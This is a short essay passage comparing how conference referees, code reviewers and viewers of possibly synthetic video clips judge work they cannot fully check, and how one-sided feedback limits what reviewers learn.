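Referees and code reviewers also have far more to inspect than a viewer does. A viewer can't go back to the scene behind a clip, and often can't find out where the clip came from. A STOC paper has to contain every proof needed to evaluate it, and a code reviewer can usually run the program. But referees and code reviewers lack the time to check everything. STOC's call for papers lets referees choose how much to read beyond the first twelve pages, which must be written for theorists in general rather than for specialists. A referee who skips a lemma on page 40 has to judge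 whether it is likely to be true, much as a viewer has to judge whether the events in a clip are likely to have happened.

People often learn whether code or a proof is correct later, when users run the code or other researchers build on the theorem, whereas many clips are never confirmed as real or synthetic. These later discoveries could help reviewers learn which cues to trust, as feedback helped Czech readers recognise AI-written passages. However, reviewers hear mostly about bad work they accepted. If they reject a correct proof or sound code because it looked wrong, its author may give up, and the reviewers never learn of their mistake.
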